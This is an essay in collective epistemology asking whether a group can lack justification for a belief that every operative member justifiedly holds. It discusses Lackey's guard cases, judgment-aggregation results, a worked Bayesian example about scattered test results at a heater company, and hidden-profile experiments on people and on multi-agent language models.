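# Cases where every member of a group is justified in a belief but the group is not

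## What it means for a group to be justified in a belief

People often credit groups with beliefs. A newspaper might report that a government believes a foreign election was rigged, or that a board of directors thinks the company needs new leadership. Collective epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies such beliefs, asks what it takes for a group to believe something and what it takes for the group to be justified in that belief, which means, roughly, that the group has good enough grounds for it. The second question matters for blame. In an overview for The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that we can't hold a group fully responsible for what it did without some view of what it knew or should have known.

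It seems possible for every executive of a tobacco company to know that smoking causes cancer while the company maintains that it does not. In that case, the executives' good reasons do not appear to carry over to the company, though it is natural to assume that a company has excellent reason to believe something if everyone who runs it does.

Written as a principle, with p standing for any claim, the natural guess is:

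> If every operative member of a group justifiedly believes p, then the group justifiedly believes p.

An operative member is one who has a part in settling what the group believes. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman proposed a closely related principle, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* entry. Other things being equal, a group is better justified in believing p the more of its members justifiedly believe p and the fewer justifiedly reject it. Lackey grants that Goldman's principle is intuitively plausible but thinks it is false. The principle should be easiest to satisfy when all members justifiedly believe p, so a group that still lacks justification in that case is a problem for both principles.

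### Justification in one person

A belief can be true without being justified, as when someone guesses the right answer. It can also be justified but false, as when a good forgery deceives a careful reader. Biebel (2023), in *Pragmatic encroachment and justified group belief*, gives a workable definition, on which a belief is justified if it rests on evidence strong enough to put it beyond epistemic criticism and the believer has also met her obligations as an inquirer, such as looking for enough evidence.

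A belief rests on the reasons or evidence for which the person actually holds it, and these may differ from the best evidence she has. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, describes a detective who has excellent evidence that Mr Big committed the crime but believes it out of wishful thinking. Her belief is unjustified because she does not base it on that evidence. Philosophers say that she has propositional justification (her evidence supports the claim) but lacks doxastic justification (which requires the belief itself to be justified).

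A belief based on good evidence may still be unjustified. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Turri about two jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper. Both know that the defendant had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper sees that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper relies on the same facts, but she thinks they make his guilt likely because of a tea-leaf reading. Only Miss Proper is justified in believing him guilty.

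A person can also lose justification she would otherwise have, and evidence that takes it away is called a defeater. In Silva's example, knowing that Tweety is a bird is a good reason to think that Tweety flies, until one learns that somebody has cut her wings. More controversially, evidence that a person does not have can also defeat her justification if she ought to have had it. This is usually called a normative defeater. Schwengerer, in *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification*, illustrates it with Hilary Kornblith's example of a physicist who stops listening whenever colleagues come near an objection to his pet theory, skips talks where objections might come up and leaves unfriendly papers unread. Everything he knows supports the theory, but his belief is unjustified because he has deliberately avoided learning anything that might count against it.

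### From the members to the group

Applying these ideas to groups assumes that groups have beliefs, which some philosophers have denied. Anthony Quinton called such talk "plainly metaphorical" and held that to say the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. L. Jonathan Cohen argued that believing something involves a disposition to feel that it is true, and organisations have no feelings. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, reply that Cohen built his account of belief by considering individual people, so even if it is right about them, it shows little about groups. The dispute may not matter much for questions of justification. A group asserts things, reasons from them and acts on them, and it can do so on good or bad grounds whether or not "belief" is the ideal word for its attitude.

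The more consequential disagreement is over how a group's belief depends on its members. On a summative account, the group's belief is a function of what the members believe. In the simplest version, a group believes p if and only if all or most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert's best-known objection, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, concerns two committees with the same members, all of whom believe that the library has a million volumes. The Library Committee may well believe it too, but the Food Committee has no view because the library is outside its remit. Some summativists add the condition, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* entry, that the members must also know what most of them believe. That does not seem to help, because the people on the Food Committee could discuss the library and learn what the others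 believe without the committee forming an opinion about it.

Gilbert also argues that a group can believe something that none of its members believes. Joe, wanting to be pleasant, tells Karen that it is a lovely day, and Karen agreeably says yes. When Fred comes along grumbling about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Gilbert and Pilchman think she is right about what she and Joe believe together, whatever either of them privately thinks of the weather. The example is slight, and a summativist could answer that Karen is just being polite for both of them. But it shows that Joe and Karen have openly presented a view as theirs, and each could now complain if the other contradicted it to Fred.

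That thought leads to a non-summative account, on which a group's belief is not simply a function of its members' beliefs. *Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987) proposes that a group believes p when its members jointly accept p. They do this when each openly shows willingness to let p stand as the group's view, provided the others do the same. Joint acceptance is a decision, so people can make it for reasons unrelated to whether p is true.

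Accounts of justification are split in a similar way to accounts of belief, but the two splits are separate. Goldman's account of group justification is summative. He holds that a person's belief is justified when a generally reliable process produced it, and he extends the idea to the procedures, such as majority voting, that turn members' opinions into a group's view. The group's belief is justified if enough of the members' opinions were justified and the procedure mostly yields true beliefs when it starts from true ones. This comes close to making the principle true, because when every operative member is justified, only a flaw in the procedure can leave the group's belief unjustified.

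Frederick Schmitt defends a non-summative account, on which a group justifiedly believes p if and only if it has a good reason to believe p and believes p for that reason. Something is the group's reason only if the members would properly and openly express willingness to accept it jointly as the group's reason. (Recent versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describe Schmitt as requiring every member to have a justified belief, but the formula quoted in the earlier version contains no such requirement.) If Schmitt is right, the principle fails easily, because the members may all have excellent private reasons for p, and these do not count as the group's reasons unless the members would accept them jointly. Critics and defenders of joint acceptance disagree about whether this result is a fact about groups or a defect in the account.

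### Which members count

The principle is restricted to operative members because nobody thinks that a tobacco company's view of smoking depends on what the night cleaners believe. Silva and Schwengerer both trace this restriction to the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. Everyone on a small committee may be an operative member, while a firm where the chief executive makes most of the decisions may have only one. In that case, the principle amounts to the claim that the firm is justified whenever its chief executive is.

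Simion (2022), in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups', Jennifer Lackey*, doubts that operative members have this kind of authority. In the imaginary country of Darmania, nearly everyone believes in witches on no evidence at all, and only the king and a government of three know there are none. Simion finds it natural to say that Darmanians believe in witches, although their rulers do not. If instead the population knows there are no witches and the king and his ministers superstitiously believe in them, it seems natural to say that Darmanians know there are no witches.

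These verdicts are compelling, but "Darmanians" may just be a name for the population, which has no procedure for settling what it believes and so no operative members. If asked what the government of Darmania believes, most people would look to the king and his ministers. Simion draws a similar distinction in the same review between "the jury", which exists only through the rules governing it, and "the jurors", who are the same people considered without those rules. Simion still thinks someone could build a Darmania-style case for an organised group such as a philosophy department, but does not spell one out. For companies, boards and juries, the restriction to operative members seems safe enough, though it is not always clear who counts as one.

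The restriction also makes the principle stronger, since it implies that the group is justified whenever the people in charge are. Suppose every director justifiedly believes something, but a junior chemist has test results that undermine it, and the company is unjustified as a result. This case refutes the principle as stated, but not a weaker version that requires every member, including the chemist, to be justified. A case where every member is justified and the group is not would refute both.

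### Two directions of divergence

In a divergence case, a group and its members differ in what they believe or are justified in believing. A divergence argument uses such a case against summative accounts, on the grounds that the group's status cannot be a simple function of its members' if the two can differ.

Most of these arguments use cases in which a group is justified but none of its members is. Silva describes a jury made up entirely of people like Miss Improper, all privately convinced of the defendant's guilt by reading tea leaves. They know that jurors shouldn't rely on tea leaves, so in deliberation they reason only from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, and they reach their verdict just as Miss Proper would. The jury's belief looks justified although no juror's is. In another of Silva's cases, a corporate board comes to believe p after studying complicated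 evidence together. Days later, without the charts in front of them, the directors each privately lose confidence and suspend judgement, while assuming that the others still believe p. They go on asserting p and acting on it for the board, and Silva thinks that the board still justifiedly believes it.

Biebel finds both cases difficult to imagine. People often remain justified in a conclusion after forgetting the details that led them to it, so it is odd for every director to give up p instead of trusting the earlier work. This seems fair as a point about how the directors would behave, but weaker as an objection to the case, which only needs to be possible.

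The reverse case, in which the members are justified and the group is not, has had less attention. The tobacco company seems to be an example. A justified group with no justified members shows that justified members are not necessary for group justification, while an unjustified group whose members are all justified shows that they are not sufficient. One can accept either result without the other. Lackey accepts only the second, because her Group Epistemic Agent Account requires justified members and adds further conditions that a group may fail to meet. Biebel describes Lackey as committed to denying that there are any genuine cases of divergence, but this is accurate only for the first kind of case, since her account allows the second.

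### Three ways of not being justified

"The group is not justified in believing p" can describe quite different situations. Suppose Brown's detective belongs to a squad and has given up wishful thinking, and she and all her colleagues now believe on excellent evidence that Mr Big committed the crime.

- **The squad has no belief about Mr Big.** Perhaps nobody has put the question to it as a squad, which leaves it in the position of the Food Committee. Or it has considered the question and suspended judgement, which may be quite proper if its rules set a high bar.
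- **The squad believes that Mr Big did it, on bad grounds.** Its members have the evidence, but the squad names him because the police chief wants an arrest before the election, and it would have named him whatever the evidence showed.
- **The squad holds that Mr Big is innocent, on bad grounds.** He pays for the squad's new cars, and its members have agreed to clear him.

All three are exceptions to the principle as stated, but they are not equally damaging. In the first, the members hold the belief but the squad does not. The squad may still have ample grounds for a belief it has not formed, so calling it "unjustified" suggests a fault it may not have. A defender of the principle can amend it to say that if the group believes p, and every operative member justifiedly believes p, then the group justifiedly believes p. Only the second situation is a counterexample to the amended principle,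 because it is the only one in which the squad and its members believe the same thing but differ in whether they are justified.

The third situation is the most striking and the easiest to dispute. The squad's official position, the view it states and acts on whatever its members think, is that Mr Big is innocent. If official positions are beliefs, as the joint acceptance account holds, the squad has an unjustified belief that contradicts the justified beliefs of all its members. On the simple summative account, the squad believes that Mr Big is guilty, because all its members do, and its public statement is a lie.

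## Members whose reasons contradict one another

A group can lack justification for a belief that every member justifiedly holds, even when nobody is dishonest or careless. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey describes 99 guards at Stateville Correctional Centre who know that only three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, could be planning an escape. The first 33 guards justifiedly believe that Alan alone is planning one, the next 33 that Bart alone is, and the last 33 that Chris alone is. Each of the 99 deduces, and so justifiedly believes, that someone is planning an escape.

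On a summative account of group justification, the guards as a group must be justified too. But a guard with good reason to think only Alan is planning an escape also has good reason to think Bart and Chris are not, and those beliefs must also count on a summative account.

| Claim | Guards 1–33 | Guards 34–66 | Guards 67–99 | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan is planning an escape | Yes | No | No | 33 to 66 |
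| Bart is planning an escape | No | Yes | No | 33 to 66 |
| Chris is planning an escape | No | No | Yes | 33 to 66 |
| Someone is planning an escape | Yes | Yes | Yes | 99 to 0 |

For each suspect, a two-to-one majority of the guards denies that this suspect is planning an escape. The group also knows there are no other suspects, so it seems justified in concluding that no one is planning an escape, which no guard believes. But the group is also justified in believing that someone is planning an escape, as the bottom row shows. Lackey calls this the Group Justification Paradox.

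A summativist might require a majority of more than two-thirds for group belief. Since 66 is exactly two-thirds of 99, the group would then have no view about any of the three men. But the problem would return with ten suspects and ten equal blocks of guards, because 90 per cent of the guards would believe that any given suspect is not planning an escape. Alternatively, the summativist could forbid the group to conclude that no one is planning an escape. The group would still hold the inconsistent beliefs that someone is, that it must be Alan, Bart or Chris, and that it is none of them.

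### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

The paradox comes from counting the guards' opinions on both the premises and the conclusion, but real groups often vote on only some of these. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* compares two ways of doing so. Under a conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the conclusion, and the group takes no view on the premises. Under a premise-based procedure, members vote on each premise, and the group works out the conclusion from the results.

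For the guards, the premises are the three claims about individual suspects. If they vote on the conclusion, they agree by 99 to 0 that someone is planning an escape. If they vote on the premises, they clear Alan, Bart and Chris by 66 to 33 each and conclude that no one is planning an escape, which every guard believes is false.

Majority votes on the reasons for a conclusion can also support it when every member rejects it. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund safety measures. They agree to do it if and only if the danger is serious, the measures would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each condition passes by two votes to one, so voting on the conditions separately would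 commit the group to the sacrifice.

The two procedures can disagree fairly easily. Suppose any one of three reasons would be enough for a conclusion, and each member of a large group independently has a 21 to 50 per cent chance of accepting each reason. List shows that a majority will then almost certainly accept the conclusion while majorities reject all three reasons. Premise-based voting then overrules a majority. Overruling a unanimous group takes a more unusual pattern of opinion, and the economist Klaus Nehring has worked out when it is possible.

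With two sufficient premises and an odd number of voters, majority voting on the premises can't overrule a conclusion everyone accepts, because if everyone accepts at least one of the two premises, one of them must have a majority. The guards' problem would therefore not have arisen with only two suspects. With three or more sufficient premises, majority voting can overrule everyone, but Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, shows that a lower threshold for accepting a premise can prevent this. If a third of the votes is enough, and everyone accepts at least one of three premises, at least one premise will pass.

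This remedy assumes that the premises are logically independent, which the guards' are not. With the bar at a third, the guards would conclude that Alan alone is planning the escape, that Bart alone is, and that Chris alone is. For more complicated questions there may be no remedy at all. Nehring proves that if a conclusion depends on at least five premises, and no single premise is either necessary or sufficient for it, then every method of voting premise by premise can overrule a unanimous group, unless one member's opinion settles every premise. (The proof covers conclusions that accepting a further premise can never overturn.)

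Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, prove a related theorem that allows the premises to be logically connected. Suppose a group decides each premise only from its members' opinions on that premise, never overrules a unanimous opinion, and always reaches a complete and consistent set of answers. If the premises are connected closely enough, one member must be a dictator over them. The guards' premises meet this condition because "only Alan" excludes "only Bart", and if someone is planning an escape, clearing two suspects incriminates the third.

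If the group may leave some questions open, the theorem allows an alternative to dictatorship, in which the group takes a view on a premise only when everyone in a fixed set of members agrees. When that set includes all 99 guards, the group believes that someone is planning an escape but has no opinion about who. That would be sensible to tell the warden. But a single dissenting guard could stop the group from ever forming a view about a suspect.

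### Lackey's account

A consistent set of answers isn't necessarily a justified one, so a choice of voting procedure doesn't settle whether the guards as a group are justified. Lackey's Group Epistemic Agent Account is meant to. Simion and Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, both give it in full. In slightly plainer words, a group justifiedly believes p if and only if:

1. (a) a significant percentage of its operative members justifiedly believe p, and (b) the bases of those beliefs, put together, form a coherent set of beliefs; and
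2. if the members disclosed all the evidence relevant to p and deliberated about it rationally, as their obligations as individual inquirers and as a group require, no further evidence would emerge that, added to those bases, would leave p insufficiently probable.

Clause 1(a) makes the group's justification depend on its members'. It doesn't require unanimity, so an academic department can have a justified belief even if one member is sceptical. Lackey doesn't specify exactly what percentage of members must be justified.

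Clause 1(b) requires the members' bases for believing p to fit together, even if each member's basis is good on its own.

Clause 2 is about evidence that the members have not used, and what would happen if they shared all their evidence and thought it through. Because it mentions their obligations, it also covers normative defeaters. In one of Silva's examples, three detectives stop work after ten minutes with good evidence that someone has stolen a painting, when five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. Philosophers disagree about whether a group's justification should depend on evidence that only some of its members have.

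The guards satisfy clause 1(a), since all 99 justifiedly believe that someone is planning an escape. They fail clause 1(b) because some base this belief on Alan alone planning one, others on Bart alone planning one, and the rest on Chris alone planning one, and no two of these bases can be true together. So the group is not justified in believing that someone is planning an escape, which removes one of the two claims that make up the paradox.

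The account also rules out a justified group belief that no one is planning an escape, which fails clause 1(a) because no guard believes it. Even the belief that Alan is innocent fails, although 66 guards justifiedly hold it, because half of them base it on Bart being the only culprit and the other half on Chris being the only culprit. The account therefore avoids the contradiction by leaving the guards, as a group, with no justified belief about whether there will be an escape or who is behind it. This is a serious drawback, because if 99 guards each came separately to the warden with good reason to expect an escape, the warden would be foolish not to put more people on watch.

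### Do the guards have a group belief at all?

Lackey has a parallel account of group belief, on which a group believes p only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe p on bases that are not substantively incoherent together. She calls a state that fails this test "base fragile". One of her reasons for the requirement is that new evidence can undermine some members' bases while strengthening others'. If the guards learned that Alan had moved to another prison, for example, the first block would lose its reason to expect an escape, while the other two blocks would become more confident in theirs. Lackey concludes that the apparent group belief is only a collection of individual beliefs.

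Nagel doubts that groups with clashing reasons should be excluded in this way. She imagines an anti-vaccination group whose members all believe that a certain vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half of them think that the disease is serious but that the company faked its data and is selling overpriced saline. The other half think that the disease is trivial, and some of these even accept that the vaccine works against it. Yet the shared belief helps explain what the group does and why it also believes that government spending on the vaccine is a waste of money. The group might expel anyone who denied the shared belief, and we might want to hold the group responsible for acting on it.

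Nagel suggests that we could call the group's belief irrational. An individual can also rely on conflicting beliefs that she never considers together, and new evidence can then lead her toward opposite conclusions. We usually say that such a person has an irrational belief, not that she has no belief. Nagel accepts that enough incoherence might make it doubtful whether there is an agent at all, but wants a fuller account of how much incoherence that would take.

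I find Nagel's view of the vaccine group more convincing, because the belief is a large part of what keeps the group together. The guards are a less clear case, because nothing in Lackey's description suggests that they have done anything as a group with their shared opinion.

This matters for the principle that a group is justified if all its operative members are. If Lackey is right about belief, the guards as a group don't believe that anyone is planning an escape. Like the squad that has no view about Mr Big, they are then not a counterexample to the amended principle, which covers only beliefs that the group actually holds. If Nagel is right that a group can hold a belief on clashing grounds, and Lackey is right that such grounds don't justify it, then the guards can hold an unjustified group belief that each of them is justified in holding, which would be a counterexample. So Lackey's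 account of belief makes her own example less damaging to the principle. The paradox is still a problem for summativists, since it relies only on their way of counting.

### Which conflicts do the damage

Members often have different reasons for the same belief, and this is usually harmless or even helpful. Silva gives two versions of a case about a possible art theft. Three detectives are considering three suspects, and each detective has separate evidence. In the harmless version, all the evidence points to the same suspect, and nothing one detective knows undermines what another knows. The detectives tell each other only that their evidence strongly supports the claim that someone stole the painting, perhaps because they lack time to explain the details. The team seems justified in believing that there was a theft.

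In the other version, each detective's evidence points to a different suspect. Silva argues that the team is then unjustified, because the members' combined evidence does not support the guilt of any one suspect and therefore does not support the claim that there was a theft. This does not follow, because evidence can make it very likely that someone committed a theft while leaving it wide open who did.

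Some invented numbers for the guards show the difference. Suppose that, before any evidence, there is a 70 per cent chance that no one is planning an escape and a 10 per cent chance for each of the three inmates. Each block of guards then finds a rope under its own suspect's mattress. Suppose that each find is independent of the others and a hundred times more likely if that inmate is planning an escape than if another inmate is or no one is. A guard who knows only about Alan's rope should be about 94 per cent confident that someone is planning an escape. If the guards pool their evidence, each guard's confidence in their own suspect's guilt should fall to about 33 per cent, but their confidence that someone is planning an escape should rise to about 98 per cent.

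Now suppose that each block also has evidence that clears the other two inmates, such as a record showing that they were locked in isolation. Each block's total evidence is a hundred times more likely if its own suspect is planning an escape than if no one is, and a hundred times less likely if either of the others is. A guard who knows only one block's evidence should still be about 93 per cent confident that someone is planning an escape. But when the evidence is pooled, each inmate has one block's evidence against him and two blocks' evidence clearing him, so the probability that someone is planning an escape is less than 1 per cent.

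Lackey's description fits both versions, since in each one every guard has good reason to believe that one inmate is guilty and the others are not. Clause 1(b) also gives the same result for both, if the guards' bases are their beliefs about who is guilty. In the version with only the ropes, I think Lackey can say at most that the group has strong evidence for an escape but doesn't yet properly base its belief on that evidence. The group would then have propositional but not doxastic justification, and the guards could fix this by talking to each other and giving up their separate theories. In the version with the isolation records, talking would destroy the case for an escape. Conflict is therefore damaging when some members' evidence undermines the support that other members' evidence gives to the shared conclusion, and much less serious when members merely disagree about the details.

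List describes a case where ignoring this looser kind of agreement would be a bad mistake. A space agency's board of experts has to judge whether a shuttle is safe. If there is a fault, each expert is more likely than not to realise that something is wrong, but has a less than even chance of identifying the faulty part. If the experts judge independently and are also more likely than not to recognise a safe shuttle, a vote on whether the shuttle is safe becomes almost certain to give the right answer as the board gets larger. A part-by-part vote, however, would almost always pass a faulty shuttle, because no part would get a majority against it.

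Unanimity can also be misleading. In an example of Nehring's, two people are considering an investment that would return ten times their money if two independent events both happened and would otherwise lose it all. One of them gives the first event a 90 per cent chance and the second 10 per cent, and the other has these figures the other way round. Both put the chance of success at 9 per cent, just too low to be worth it. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 per cent for each and 25 per cent for both, which makes it an excellent investment. (Another way of averaging, the geometric mean, brings the answer back to 9 per cent.)

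Nehring thinks their shared refusal should stand if the money is their own. If they are trustees investing for a child, they may have good reason to overrule it, because their opinions about the investment come entirely from their opinions about the two events and add no information. But the shuttle experts may be able to tell that something is wrong without being able to tell what. The warden would need to know whether the guards are more like the trustees or the shuttle experts, and could not learn this just from a report that all 99 of them expect an escape.

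## Counterevidence scattered among the members

The guards at Stateville had rival theories about who was planning an escape, but a group's combined evidence can refute a belief that all its members share even when they don't disagree about anything.

Suppose three people run a company that makes heaters. From long experience with similar products, each starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the new model is safe. Each then sees the result of a different test, and each result is ten times as likely if the heater is unsafe as if it is safe. The tests are independent in the sense that someone who already knew whether the heater was safe would learn nothing about one result from the others. None of the three tells anyone their result.

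By Bayes' theorem, each bad result divides the odds that the heater is safe by ten.

| Bad results taken into account | Odds that the heater is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| One | 99 to 10 | 91% |
| Two | 99 to 100 | 50% |
| Three | 99 to 1,000 | 9% |

Each member knows of one bad result and so remains about 91 per cent confident that the heater is safe. All three would vote that it is safe, and averaging their confidence would give 91 per cent again. Yet anyone who knew all three results should think the heater is probably dangerous.

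The example doesn't depend on 91 per cent being high enough for a justified belief that a heater is safe. If the odds start at 9,999 to 1 and five members each see a different bad result, each of them should be 99.9 per cent confident, while the five results together again justify only 9 per cent confidence. With enough members, each can be as close to certain as we like.

If all three members had seen the same test, sharing it should leave the company at 91 per cent. But a chair who heard each of them mention a bad result, and took these for three separate tests, would wrongly conclude that the heater was unsafe. So the members need to tell each other where their evidence came from, as well as how strong it is.

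The company believes that the heater is safe, and every operative member justifiably believes it too. If the unshared results count against the company, its belief is unjustified, and the amended principle from the first section is false. The example also threatens the weaker principle that requires every member to be justified, since nobody here is like the junior chemist, whose own results undermine the belief. On Lackey's Group Epistemic Agent Account, the members' bases are coherent, but full disclosure would reveal all three results, so the company is not justified.

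### Guards who hold each other's defeaters

In another of Lackey's guard cases, someone has stolen a famous painting from a museum, and each of 100 guards justifiedly believes that the thief was a man. Their reasons differ but could all be true together. For each reason, however, some guard has a defeater.

Three guards, for example, might each have a different reason to believe that a thief was a man. Ruth saw a bearded figure on camera, Omar heard a deep voice, and Lena found a man's glove beside the empty frame. However, Omar knows that the camera was replaying an old recording, Lena knows that the voice came from a radio, and Ruth knows that the glove is the caretaker's. None of them has any reason to doubt their own clue, so all three are justified. But if they shared what they know, they would have no reason left to believe that the thief was a man.

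The combined heater results support the opposite of what the members believe. The guards' evidence only leaves them with no reason to think the thief was a man, without suggesting that the thief was a woman.

Lackey finds it intuitive that the museum guards, as a group, are not justified. Silva argues for a similar verdict about his detectives with conflicting suspects. Nearly all philosophers accept that when a person's belief depends on evidence, it is justified only if her total evidence supports it. If groups were exempt from this requirement, group justification would have so little to do with truth that it would hardly be justification. The argument is persuasive if a group's total evidence includes evidence its members have not shared with one another, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

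### What counts as the group's evidence

On the pooled view, a group's evidence includes everything that any member has as evidence. On the shared view, it includes only evidence that most members have. The philosopher Brian Hedden instead identifies a group's evidence with what the group knows, and accepts a non-summative account of group knowledge. On his view, a group can have evidence that no member has, and can lack evidence that every member has.

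These views give very different results for the heater company.

| View of group evidence | Three different bad results | One bad result seen by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 9% | 91% |
| Shared by most members | 99% | 91% |
| What the group knows | From 9% to 99%, depending on which results the company knows | 91% or 99%, depending on whether the company knows the result |

The shared view handles this case badly. Each of the three bad results is unknown to most members, so on this view none of the results counts, and the company should be more confident than any of the people who run it. If every member had seen the same bad result, it would count, and the company should be less confident. The view therefore implies that the company should be more confident when its members have seen three bad results between them than when they have all seen the same one.

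Hedden's view avoids this, but whether the company is unjustified on that view depends on what it takes for a company to know something. If the three results are in a company database that nobody reads, one could argue that the company knows them or that it doesn't.

Brown, who thinks Lackey's second clause needs a defence, raises three objections to the pooled view. First, if false claims can be evidence, groups will routinely have contradictory evidence, because one member's evidence will include a claim and another's will include its denial. Second, some of a member's evidence is plainly not the group's. An academic who has secretly signed a contract with another university has evidence that she is leaving, but her department doesn't. Third, many philosophers think that a claim is part of someone's evidence only if they believe or know it, and a group doesn't believe or know something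 just because one member does. Brown adds that the pooled view would be hard to reconcile with Lackey's denial that a group knows everything its members know between them.

The contract example is also a problem for Lackey's second clause. Suppose the department believes that its logic course will run next year, because the academic who is secretly leaving always teaches it. Full disclosure would reveal the contract, so the department's belief is unjustified under the clause, though it seems perfectly reasonable. The heater company's belief doesn't seem similarly reasonable, probably because people who run a heater company ought to report bad test results, while the academic may keep her plans to herself for now. Lackey might reply that members need to disclose only what they are obliged to, but then the disclosure would no longer be full.

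Members' unshared evidence might support or undermine a group's belief without belonging to the group. Silva compares this to testimony. If a physicist tells a layperson that there is conclusive evidence for a theory, that evidence helps make the layperson's belief reasonable, even if the layperson could never understand it. If members' evidence can affect a group's belief in a similar way, Brown's objections refute the pooled view as an account of what evidence a group has, but the three test results could still take away the company's justification.

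### Members as witnesses

Lackey could instead appeal to the principle that a group can gain a justified belief from its members' opinions only if the members' combined evidence justifies that belief. Brown points out that Lackey rejects a similar principle about testimony, on which a listener can gain a justified belief from a speaker only if the speaker's own belief is justified.

In one of Lackey's counterexamples to the testimony principle, a creationist teacher reliably teaches evolutionary theory without believing it, and the pupils come to know it. In another, a scientist wrongly tells Millicent that an experiment has made her eyesight unreliable. She keeps trusting her eyes and tells her friend Bradley what she has seen. The warning is a defeater for Millicent's belief, but Bradley doesn't know about it and has excellent reason to trust her, so his belief is justified.

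If a listener can be in a better position than the speaker, perhaps a group can be in a better position than its members. Brown tentatively sketches an account on which members testify to the group, as if to a separate person. On the version she describes, a group is justified in a belief based on its members' stated opinions if most members are reliable in what they tell it, the group relies on them in a reliable way, and the group has no defeater. The group can then be justified even if no member is, and even if their pooled evidence is against the belief.

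This account handles the prison guard case well, because the group can rely on the guards' 99 reports just as the warden could. It handles the heater case less well. Three people who are usually right have each said that the heater is safe, and the company has no defeater because nobody has told it about the tests. So the company appears to be justified in selling a product that its members' evidence shows is probably dangerous.

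The warning about Millicent's eyesight was misleading, so Bradley lost nothing by not hearing it, but the test results are a good guide to whether the heater is safe. Suppose each test gives a bad result for half of unsafe products and for one in twenty safe ones. Out of 100,000 products, 1,000 are unsafe, and about 125 of those will get three bad results, along with about 12 of the safe ones. If a company's members never share their results, and each stays confident after one bad result, the company will approve everything. It will be right about 99 per cent of products but wrong about 125 of the 137 that got three bad results.

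Whether the company counts as reliable therefore depends on which products we include. A defender of Brown's account would need a good reason to judge the company by its record on all products when its members have the information that shows this heater is in the dangerous minority.

### Silva's account

Silva proposes an alternative to Lackey's account that also takes account of members' evidence but does not require the members to be justified. On this view, a group justifiedly believes p on the basis of some evidence if and only if:

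1. that evidence is a sufficient reason to believe p, and the total evidence of enough of the operative members contains nothing that, when added to it, would make it insufficient; and
2. the group is epistemically responsible in believing p on the basis of that evidence.

A group meets the second condition if enough of its operative members fulfil the duties of inquiry that come with their roles, and if the group properly bases its belief on the evidence. For example, a teacher who grades essays has a duty to know what is in them, and a defence lawyer has a duty to learn the details of the client's case. Miss Proper differs from Miss Improper in basing her belief properly. A group can base a belief on a body of evidence even if no member relies on all of it, as long as enough members rely on each part. It can also keep basing a belief on evidence that its members once relied on but have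 since forgotten.

This allows the jury of tea-leaf readers to be justified. It can also explain why the department and the heater company differ. The academic had no duty to disclose her contract, but the company's managers may have had a duty to report the tests.

The implications of Silva's first condition for scattered evidence are less clear. He deliberately leaves "enough" vague, because the right number depends on the group, and sometimes the leader's evidence alone is enough. In a team of three equals he counts everyone's evidence, so the three bad results should defeat the company's justification. But if 300 managers ran the company and only three had seen a bad result, the condition would give no definite answer. This vagueness is awkward here, because scattered evidence is by definition evidence that few members have.

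Silva also objects to Lackey's requirement that full disclosure and rational deliberation would not bring out counterevidence, because Lackey doesn't specify how long the members are supposed to deliberate. Some counterevidence might emerge only after months or years of discussion. It seems wrong for a group's present justification to depend on that, but any cut-off looks arbitrary.

The condition may also be too demanding. On the standard theory of such conditionals, the claim that deliberation would not bring out counterevidence is true only if deliberation brings out none in any of the most similar possible situations in which the group deliberates. Suppose that a research team discusses its evidence thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, but that in a few very similar situations someone thinks of an ingenious argument that overturns the conclusion. Lackey's condition then makes the actual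 team's belief unjustified because of an argument that nobody on the team thought of or was likely to think of.

We don't hold individuals to this standard. Someone who is told by a highly reliable expert that certain evidence supports a theory can justifiedly believe it, even if she would discover the expert's mistake after long reflection. Silva sees no reason to treat a research team differently if it relied on the same expert.

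This objection works well against requiring deliberation that might uncover new arguments, but it is weak against requiring disclosure. The heater company's managers only need to say one sentence each, which doesn't take months of discussion or an ingenious argument. Lackey could weaken her condition to cover only evidence members already have and conclusions they could easily draw from it, and the heater company and the museum guards would still fail it.

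### Experiments on people

Since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a type of task called a hidden profile, psychologists have studied whether real groups pool scattered evidence. Every member gets the same set of facts, which favour a wrong option, and each also gets private facts that together show a different option is best. Stasser and Titus, and many researchers after them, found that groups tend to discuss the facts everyone already has. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups were much less likely to solve hidden profiles than the same problems when every member had all the facts.

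*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses a task in which some facts are harmless on their own but decisive together. Four village leaders must choose where to evacuate before a storm. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one of four other facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts together imply that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two that the tunnel is blocked, so the leaders should drive to North Hill.

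Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to 96 people in groups of four. Before discussion, 12.5 per cent of those with scattered facts chose correctly. After a 15-minute online chat, 38.5 per cent did. Among people who had all the facts from the start, 60.4 per cent chose correctly without any discussion.

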